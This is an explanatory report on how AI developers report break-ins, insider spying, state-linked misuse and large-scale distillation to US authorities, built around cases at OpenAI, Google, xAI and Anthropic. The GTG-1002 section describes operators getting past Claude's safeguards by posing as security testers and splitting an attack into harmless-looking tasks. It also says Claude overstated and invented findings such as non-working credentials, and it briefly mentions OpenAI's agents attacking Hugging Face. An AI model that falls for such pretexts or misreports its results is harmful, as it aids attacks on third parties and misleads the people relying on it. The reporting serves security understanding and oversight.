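# How AI Developers Report Break-ins and State-Linked Activity to Government

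## What do AI developers have to report, and to whom?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include Google, Meta, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Foreign governments have reason to steal from these companies and to use their products. The companies therefore sometimes learn things that police and intelligence agencies want to know, such as who has tried to break into their systems, whether an employee is spying, and which accounts a foreign state appears to run. In the United States, developers share much of this information by choice, although some laws now require them to report in specific circumstances.

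The larger developers employ people for this work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) introduced Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates cases of misuse. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

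### Four kinds of event

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a developer's own systems, premises or models. In May 2026, for example, malware hidden in a common open-source software library reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from some of the company's code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or its intellectual property. The details would still have been useful to a government, because the malware was part of a broader attack and many other companies' software uses the same library. The worst intrusion would reach the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a government would want to know quickly if a rival state had copied them.

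An insider can spy on a company without breaking in. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of using or trying to use a hidden device to record conversations in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings there often covered OpenAI's unpublished technical progress and its dealings with government, so the government's secrets were at stake too. If a foreign intelligence service is involved, an insider case can also reveal its interests and methods. A company can't easily find out whether one is involved, because it can search its own offices and logs but cannot compel a bank or a telephone company to hand over records. Even the government may need time. In mid-October it had not said whether Alfozan acted alone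 or for a state, according to Washington Post reporting in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Later that month investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, EconoTimes reported in *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026).

State-linked account abuse occurs when people thought to work for a government use a developer's ordinary service in ways that break its terms. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to help attack about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, lists the group as likely linked to China. A judgement about who is behind an operation is called an attribution, and analysts usually state how confident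 they are in it. The victims in such a case are mostly outside the developer's own organisation, and the developer may know about the attack before they do.

The developer may also be able to read the operators' internal documents. OpenAI found that the people behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America had mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An intelligence agency would ordinarily have to intercept such documents or recruit someone to supply them. Such reports need careful reading, though, because their writers have a motive to exaggerate their successes to a superior.

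Large-scale distillation is harder to classify as a break-in or as state-linked activity. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it at scale against the owner's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges did not require breaking into Anthropic's systems, and attributing them to companies leaves open what part, if any, the Chinese state played.

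The US government is interested largely because of its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. If much of Chinese models' progress comes from distilling American ones, that progress is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic makes this argument, and adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. The traffic also shows what a competitor wants to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. How much any Chinese developer depends on distillation remains uncertain, and the debate has rested mainly on the targeted companies' own disclosures, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

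These events can overlap. GTG-1002 abused accounts at Anthropic to break into systems elsewhere, and a spy on the staff could help an outside hacker get in. The classification is still useful because the facts of a case largely determine which authority can act on it.

### Who can receive a report

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the obvious agency to tell when a suspect is on American soil. It can get search warrants, question witnesses and make arrests, and it leads counterintelligence work inside the country. In the conference-room case, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to study the recording device and identify the employee who planted it, and had then referred the matter to the FBI, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September, and the FBI made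 its arrest on 9 October.

An arrest is much less likely when the attacker is in another country, so warning other targets may be more useful. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, issues such warnings. To make them useful, it needs indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that let others detect the same attacker.

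The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications. It can compare the traces a developer reports with what it already knows about foreign hackers, which can strengthen or overturn an attribution. Secrecy rules may prevent it from telling the developer the result. The other intelligence agencies can use a report in similar ways to learn what a foreign government is trying to obtain and whom it employs.

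A newer body might also take an interest. In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, but that does not make it a place to file reports.

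The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates advanced models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. It could use a report to examine what a stolen or distilled model can do, but it cannot punish anyone. The department's export-control officials can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. The State Department can raise a case with other governments. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic named the three Chinese companies, the department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about all three and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security.

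Congress can summon executives to hearings, demand documents and write laws. In the same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill on adversarial distillation. The bill would require the executive branch to identify the foreign entities responsible and to set up a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to share what they know. It would also create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them.

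State governments differ from other recipients because they can also sue the company that reports. California's emergency services office takes certain AI incident reports under state law. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as YAC News reported in *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

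Foreign authorities can investigate on their own territory and protect people whom American agencies have no duty to protect. Part of the Russian operation in Latin America, for example, appeared to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia, whose governments had a more direct interest in the evidence than the US government did.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Developers communicate with these bodies in different ways, and the terms for these are easy to confuse. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief that tried to distinguish them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares three activities by timing, direction and purpose.

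| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing | Between all participants | Learning together and preventing harm |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from company to authority | Keeping the authority aware and able to oversee |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and repairing it |

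Anthropic passed technical indicators about distillation to other developers, cloud providers and authorities, which fits the description of information sharing. OpenAI was doing incident response when it isolated the infected devices in May 2026, replaced credentials and called in a forensics firm. Incident reporting, in the Forum's sense, is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets a definition, and is normally required by a law or an agreement.

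OpenAI's call to the FBI about the recorder is harder to classify. OpenAI made it in response to a single event and gave information to an authority, as with an incident report, but American law generally doesn't require crime victims to call the police. The Forum allows for such cases by accepting that a report to government can be voluntary.

Direction is probably the most useful of the three dimensions for judging relations between developers and government. A company that shares information expects some back, but one that files an incident report may hear nothing more. Reciprocity here means what the government gives in return for a report, whether an investigation, a warning, intelligence or legal protection.

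A reporting law would bind the Forum's members, and its brief favours narrow duties, so there is reason for some caution about its design advice. The definitions do not depend on that advice, and they help to show how little formal sharing with government the industry had arranged by the spring of 2026. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. More than a year later, they had piloted the exchange only among themselves, and the Forum was still exploring what it might appropriately share with government partners. Anything officials learned from developers in that period would have come mostly from individual companies.

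### Private and public reports

A developer reporting to an authority in confidence can hand over account records, names and raw technical traces. It has reason to leave some of this out of a public report, such as a blog post or a stock-market filing, to protect its customers and to avoid showing the attackers how it caught them.

A developer also has more audiences to please when it reports publicly. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its distillation findings for "everyone with a stake in the outcome", which includes legislators and competitors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that tried to sway arguments over American technology policy, in which OpenAI itself has interests.

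A company can publish a case and also report it privately. In October 2026, OpenAI published an account of the Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian case, and said it had shared information on both with the relevant authorities, as Bot Mutiny noted. Other public statements give no details of individual cases. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to. Constantin quoted the sentence, which could refer to a handful of applicants or hundreds.

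Outsiders cannot see most private reports, which limits any judgement about how open developers are with government. The OpenAI recorder case became public because it led to an arrest and a court unsealed the complaint. The complaint did not name the company, which identified itself in a separate statement. If the FBI had found too little evidence for a charge, the public might never have heard of the referral.

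When developers mention a private report, they tend to be vague about it. Anthropic also uses the phrase "relevant authorities" in the distillation case. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, which does not name them. Such wording shows that some contact took place, but not when it happened, how much the company handed over, or whether the recipient could do anything with it. Some contact may never be written down, given how many former officials now work for or advise these companies. OpenAI's board, for instance, includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA.

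A company may have reported an incident to the government even if there is no public record of it. In its account of the May 2026 malware, OpenAI mentions a forensics firm and the platform providers that helped block misuse of its certificates, but no government agency. The company may have told the FBI or CISA and seen no reason to mention it, or it may have told neither.

Showing that a developer did not report a break-in takes positive evidence, and there is some in one case. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not alert the FBI, and the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, through the New York Times, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports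 that the executives also informed the board, and that they did not tell law enforcement because they did not believe the hacker had ties to a foreign government. All of this came from anonymous sources who spoke to the newspaper. Without them, nobody outside the company could have distinguished this breach from one that OpenAI had reported to the FBI in confidence.

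## Which break-ins and spying cases have developers reported?

In 2023 OpenAI's executives kept a break-in from the FBI. But when the company found a hidden recorder in 2026, it told the FBI, which made an arrest nine days after the discovery. Google has also referred an employee to the authorities. It is much less clear whom Anthropic told when outsiders gained access to one of its restricted models in April 2026. The intruders in all of these cases were people, unlike in cases where a developer's own AI model broke into someone else's systems.

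### The forum breach of 2023

Jackson reported that the hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 read a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. The breach therefore exposed no model weights, but a rival could still learn a good deal from engineers' frank discussions of their designs.

OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) gives the fullest account of why they did not call law enforcement. They took the hacker for a private individual who had no known connections to any foreign state, and therefore saw no threat to national security in the breach.

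After the New York Times published the story in July 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had fixed the underlying problem and was continuing to invest in security. The statement did not address the decision about the FBI, so the reason for that decision comes from the newspaper's two anonymous sources. Neither they nor OpenAI publicly explained how the executives had formed their view of the hacker.

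A company can see which account an intruder used, which pages the intruder opened and which network address the connection came from. Such clues may point to an amateur, but they rarely rule out a state. Government hackers can route their traffic through rented or hijacked computers, and some governments pay private hackers, so a "private individual" could still be working for a state. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Platt Law, told Jackson that both state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies.

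To test their belief about who was responsible, the executives would have needed records from internet providers or a comparison with what the NSA already knew. They could get neither without the agencies they had decided not to call. They based that decision on their belief, though reporting was probably the best way to check it.

The executives may have had better evidence than the newspaper's sources described, such as a message from the hacker asking for money or credit, which a spy would be much less likely to send. Ordinary criminals also commit many break-ins, so the executives' guess may well have been right.

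But even if OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual, that was a weak reason to stay silent. The FBI investigates computer crime by private people as well as states. The stolen information would have been just as useful to a foreign government if a private hacker had sold it or posted it online. "No known connections" described only what OpenAI knew in April 2023, and the hacker could have formed connections later.

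Some employees were more worried than their managers. They thought the breach exposed a weakness that state-sponsored hackers, especially China's, could use later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Aschenbrenner told the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he was dismissed after raising security concerns with the board. OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo and that it disagreed with his description of its security. According to Morris, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. These accounts are not strictly incompatible, since an employer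 can have a formal ground for dismissing someone and other reasons for wanting to do so.

Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the memo shows that the directors had received news of the breach and a specific warning about foreign governments. They were in a position to ask the executives to call the FBI, but the press accounts do not mention any such request.

### The recorder of 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It had a microphone and a memory card, and someone had hidden it in toilet paper. The FBI later arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The evidence against him is mostly camera footage and computer logs, according to Gioino (2026) in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.

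According to the FBI's affidavit, Alfozan began planning about six weeks before the discovery. He asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. Prosecutors have not charged her. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the conference room on ten days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. He was nearby for more than four hours on 28 September, when investigators think the device was installed.

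The room had no camera until after the discovery. One was in place by 5 October, when it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board.

OpenAI told the FBI during the nine days between the discovery and the arrest. Gioino's account suggests that the two began cooperating before the camera was installed, but the exact date is not public. The public found out on 13 October. OpenAI then confirmed that it had fired the employee. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

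Prosecutors say that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him. If OpenAI had spent two weeks on an internal inquiry before calling anyone, Alfozan would probably have been in Saudi Arabia by the time it finished.

The FBI could also search places that OpenAI could not. The company copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, and many involved what may be trade secrets.

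The recorder behind the television was installed on about 28 September. If the recordings do cover the whole month, someone made some of them weeks earlier by other means, and OpenAI apparently noticed nothing at the time. The company had logs of the questions about meeting rooms, but it did not respond when Gioino asked whether anyone had been aware of them before the discovery.

### Was a foreign government behind the recorder?

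Prosecutors have described links to Saudi Arabia, but by early December 2026 they had not charged Alfozan with working for it. The single charge against him, under the federal Wiretap Act, has a maximum sentence of five years, Gioino reported. The complaint contains no explanation of why he wanted the recordings.

Senior officials hinted at a foreign link from the start. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton connected the arrest with a global race for "super intelligence" and with foreign threats to American intellectual property. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

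During arguments over bail, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi official had paid for his family's one-way ticket, according to Kanchwala's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. The judge, Alex Tse, said the offer seemed "like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

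On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. At that stage, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

Five weeks later Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January 2027.

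The Saudi connections are suspicious but may have a commercial explanation. Alfozan was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that also lists a member of the royal family as a partner, so he might have known princes and officials through business. A consulate might also help a citizen in trouble abroad who was not a spy, although an unlimited offer is unusual enough to have troubled the judge.

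In a different case from the same month, prosecutors thought they could prove state direction. On 18 November they announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, for acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. D'iu had allegedly spied on employees of Palantir, a technology company that works for the American military. The FBI said the Russian government recruited, directed and funded him. According to *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), D'iu followed one employee for nearly 30 miles and tried to photograph laptop screens in coffee shops. His handlers told him on Telegram that he was working for "the Motherland".

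Durns is writing an opinion piece, and the allegations have not gone to trial, but they still help in judging OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. D'iu would have looked like a private stalker to the employee he followed. The alleged tie to Russia was in messages and money that an employer would not normally see.

In 2026 OpenAI called the FBI without waiting to learn whether a state was involved. More than seven weeks after the search for an answer began, federal investigators with access to the suspect's computer had not settled the question. If it is that hard for the FBI, OpenAI's executives probably could not have settled it by themselves in 2023.

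The FBI was more useful in the second case because, in 2026, there was a physical device and a suspect in the United States who might flee. OpenAI had also hired a long-serving FBI official to run its corporate security the year before. Two cases are too few to show whether the company now reports break-ins as a rule, especially since another remote hack might leave no suspect to arrest.

### Former employees of Google and xAI

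The case against Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on software for Google's AI data centres, centred on a similar question about foreign ties. According to the federal indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google's investigators questioned him in December 2023, after they noticed further uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material.

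Later that month Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. About a week later, on 6 January 2024, FBI agents searched his home. When the arrest became public that March, Google said it had investigated, found the theft and quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

Google says it alerted the authorities, and the dates in the indictment suggest it did so after learning about the Chinese company. Until then, it may have thought the employee was just careless and that a signed promise was enough. Evidence of foreign involvement seems to have influenced Google's decision to report in 2023, just as the apparent lack of it influenced OpenAI's decision that spring.

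In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious offence because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Investigators were considering this kind of charge against Alfozan in October.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a former engineer to a civil court. In August 2025 it accused him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A civil suit can produce an order to return files faster than a criminal case can, and the company keeps control of it. It also puts the accusation on the public record, where the FBI can read it. The lawsuit alone does not reveal whether xAI made a separate report to the authorities.

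### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model the same day through access meant for an outside contractor. The case did not involve theft by an employee, and no foreign state is known to have been involved.

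People who use a model this way do not have its weights, and they lose access once the developer closes the account. The incident was still serious because Anthropic had restricted the model for a reason. An agency such as CISA would want to know who the users were and whether they had asked the model to find weaknesses in anyone's systems. If they had, the owners would need a warning.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* does not say when Anthropic's managers learned of the access, whether they told any authority, or what reason they gave.

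Contractors also make such cases harder to report. A contractor may discover the problem first, hold some of the logs and fear losing business if it reports what it found. The contract can require it to notify the developer, but the developer still relies on the contractor to notice the problem and report it honestly before the developer can tell the government anything.

The month before, Anthropic had leaked information twice through its own mistakes. It misconfigured a content management system, which revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. It also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither was an intrusion, because nobody had to break in to see the material, but a foreign intelligence service could have collected it as easily as anyone else.

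### How much may go undetected?

Developers can report only what they notice, and the largest companies are acting as if they expect to be targets. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta has closed the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told investors that state-backed actors might put pressure on its employees after they join, which screening job applicants cannot prevent.

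Precautions like these are evidence of worry, but they don't show how many spies there are. They also have limits. Alfozan had no right to be in the conference room, but the FBI says he got in anyway.

The newspaper's December report dealt more directly with whether the companies could keep a state out. It placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of how well a developer can protect its model weights from digital or physical theft. The scale comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work on national security. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter.

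At level 3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and ordinary insider threats. At level 4, it could stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and at level 5, most of their top-priority operations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarized the finding as insufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks.

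The ratings came from anonymous sources, but other evidence supports them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying on the record that they are "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. This admission is probably the best evidence of the three, because companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses.

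Rosen said that raising the level of security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Each of these could slow the building of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

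None of this shows how many break-ins go undetected. The RAND levels describe how well a company can resist theft, but a company that fails to stop a thief might still notice the theft. Some defences help with both resisting and noticing theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Model weights are very large files, so such a limit would slow a thief down and give staff more time to spot the transfer.

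The same limit does little to protect ideas. A forum post or an hour of recorded speech is a tiny file, and an employee can simply remember the main point of a meeting. Developers are therefore more likely to miss the theft of research secrets than the theft of weights. The hacker took research secrets from OpenAI in 2023, and prosecutors think Alfozan may also have recorded research secrets.

The known cases probably overrepresent amateurs. OpenAI's staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television, in an office whose cameras had filmed the suspect nearby for days. Ding uploaded files to an account in his own name. A professional intelligence service would try to avoid such mistakes, so its spies are probably caught less often. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of a leading American developer's weights by a foreign state is therefore only weak evidence that none has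 happened.

Some insiders make claims that go well beyond this evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies were inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Coxon had inside knowledge of Anthropic, and the claim is plausible because both companies employ many people and a rival state would gain much from spying on them. But his figure is best read as one person's strong suspicion, because there is no public case of a Chinese spy at either company to support such a precise estimate.

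The table below sets out the main cases, including the malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026.

| Case | Who inside knew | Who outside learned of it, and when | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | Staff and board, April 2023 | No law enforcement agency; the public through the press, July 2024 | Executives thought the hacker was a private individual | OpenAI fixed the flaw; a manager warned the board about foreign states |
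| Google, Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Google's investigators, December 2023 | FBI by 6 January 2024; the public, March 2024 | Google said it had found a theft | Conviction, January 2026 |
| xAI, former engineer, 2025 | xAI | A civil court, August 2025; any report to the FBI unclear | Alleged copying of confidential files | Civil lawsuit |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
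| OpenAI, malware in shared software, May 2026 | OpenAI's security staff | A forensics firm and platform providers; any report to government unclear | None for or against telling government | OpenAI isolated the devices and replaced credentials |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | OpenAI's staff, 30 September | FBI by 9 October; the public, 13 October | OpenAI had identified an employee as the suspect | Arrest and a wiretapping charge; jury selection due 20 January 2027 |

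## What have developers reported about state-linked accounts?

Developers have told the public far more about hostile users than about break-ins. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all publish threat reports that describe hostile activity they have found and often name the country they suspect. Some of these reports include only one vague sentence about what the developer told governments, and others don't mention it.

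### How the practice began

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced together that they had shut five state-affiliated hacking groups out of OpenAI's services. Two were linked to China, and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, already tracked these groups, so it could help OpenAI recognise their accounts. The hackers mostly wanted help with routine work, such as translation, background research and fixing code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them little they could not get elsewhere.

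The two companies named the groups and described what each wanted from the models, but did not publish technical traces from the accounts. Many later reports have followed the same pattern. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI reviewed two years of its own threat reports and noted that hostile users seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model.

### How an account becomes a report

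Detection often starts with classifiers, which are programs that scan traffic for signs of misuse. The developer's staff then examine what the classifiers flag. Sometimes an outsider provides the lead. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propagandist who was using Claude in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

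Investigators next try to work out what the user is doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. They usually have the user's prompts, uploaded files, sign-up details, payment records and network addresses. This information can link accounts that look unrelated. In two Chinese surveillance cases, for example, Anthropic found that the users had connected through the same exit point of a commercial virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's network address.

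Developers often learn the most about a state-linked account from its prompts. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. An AI developer may also learn of an operation early. Anthropic can sometimes watch operators plan a propaganda campaign, while a social media company usually notices it once the posts are circulating.

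Account records can also identify the wrong person. One hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, so the account details belonged to innocent customers. In other cases the developer has no prompts to read, because some business customers use a "zero data retention" service, under which the developer does not store their content. One platform used such a service to give hidden access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate.

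A developer that has every prompt sent to its own model may still see only part of an operation. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes propagandists, probably Russian, who used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could read the instructions but had no records of what the other models produced.

Investigators decide who is behind an account by comparing it with what others have published. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* of June 2025 describes users who wrote false applications for remote technology jobs. OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality, but it suspected North Korea because their behaviour matched published reports of North Korean schemes. This method is reasonable, but if the published reports are wrong, the new attribution will be wrong too, and a careful criminal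 can imitate a known group.

The attackers' skill used to be another clue that a state was involved, since an operation that needed many specialists probably had a government's budget. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable guide, because AI lets one person do work that used to take a team.

Developers can often show that an operation suits a government's interests, but showing that the government ordered or paid for it is much harder. OpenAI found users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but could not establish which institution they belonged to. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who the agency's customers were. When a Russian team designing attack drones claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence, Anthropic could not verify the claim. An intelligence agency might settle such questions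 with an intercepted call between a contractor and an official, or with an informant inside the ministry, but a developer has no lawful way to get either.

A developer can close an account at any stage. If it does so immediately, it stops the misuse but also warns the users and can no longer see what they are doing. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching. Bans may also achieve little. After Anthropic banned the platform that served researchers in unsupported countries, its operator was back within days.

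If the users are attacking someone, the developer can privately warn the victims and tell the authorities. Public reports come out much later. Some of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 date from the previous December. Early warnings matter most to people who have not yet been attacked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google told the tool's maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

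### Anthropic's GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that GTG-1002 was running attacks through Claude Code. The company spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them. It confirmed break-ins at a handful of the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November.

The operators got round Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Humans chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and the final choice of data to steal.

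Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. These peaked at several operations per second, faster than a person can type, so software was clearly doing much of the work. But Anthropic did not explain how it had divided the work into units, so nobody else can recalculate the figure.

The figure also measures effort, not success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and most of the targets had no confirmed break-in.

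Anthropic's full 13-page account of the case has two sentences about government. In one, Anthropic writes that it "coordinated with authorities as we gathered actionable intelligence" during the ten-day investigation. In the other, it writes that it "notified relevant authorities and industry partners". If these statements are accurate, at least one authority knew about the attack by around the end of September, about six weeks before the public did.

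Anthropic disclosed little else about these contacts. It did not name any agency or country it contacted, although the targets were in several countries. It gave no date for the first contact, so readers cannot tell whether it told officials before or after it began banning accounts. It also did not say whether it gave them the operators' prompts and network addresses or only a summary. Some of the targets were government agencies, and Anthropic did not explain whether it warned them directly or left that to someone else.

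Naming the agency and giving a date would probably have told the attackers little, since they had already lost their accounts and could guess that Anthropic had reported them. There may still be good reasons for some of these omissions. For example, an agency might have asked Anthropic not to discuss an open investigation.

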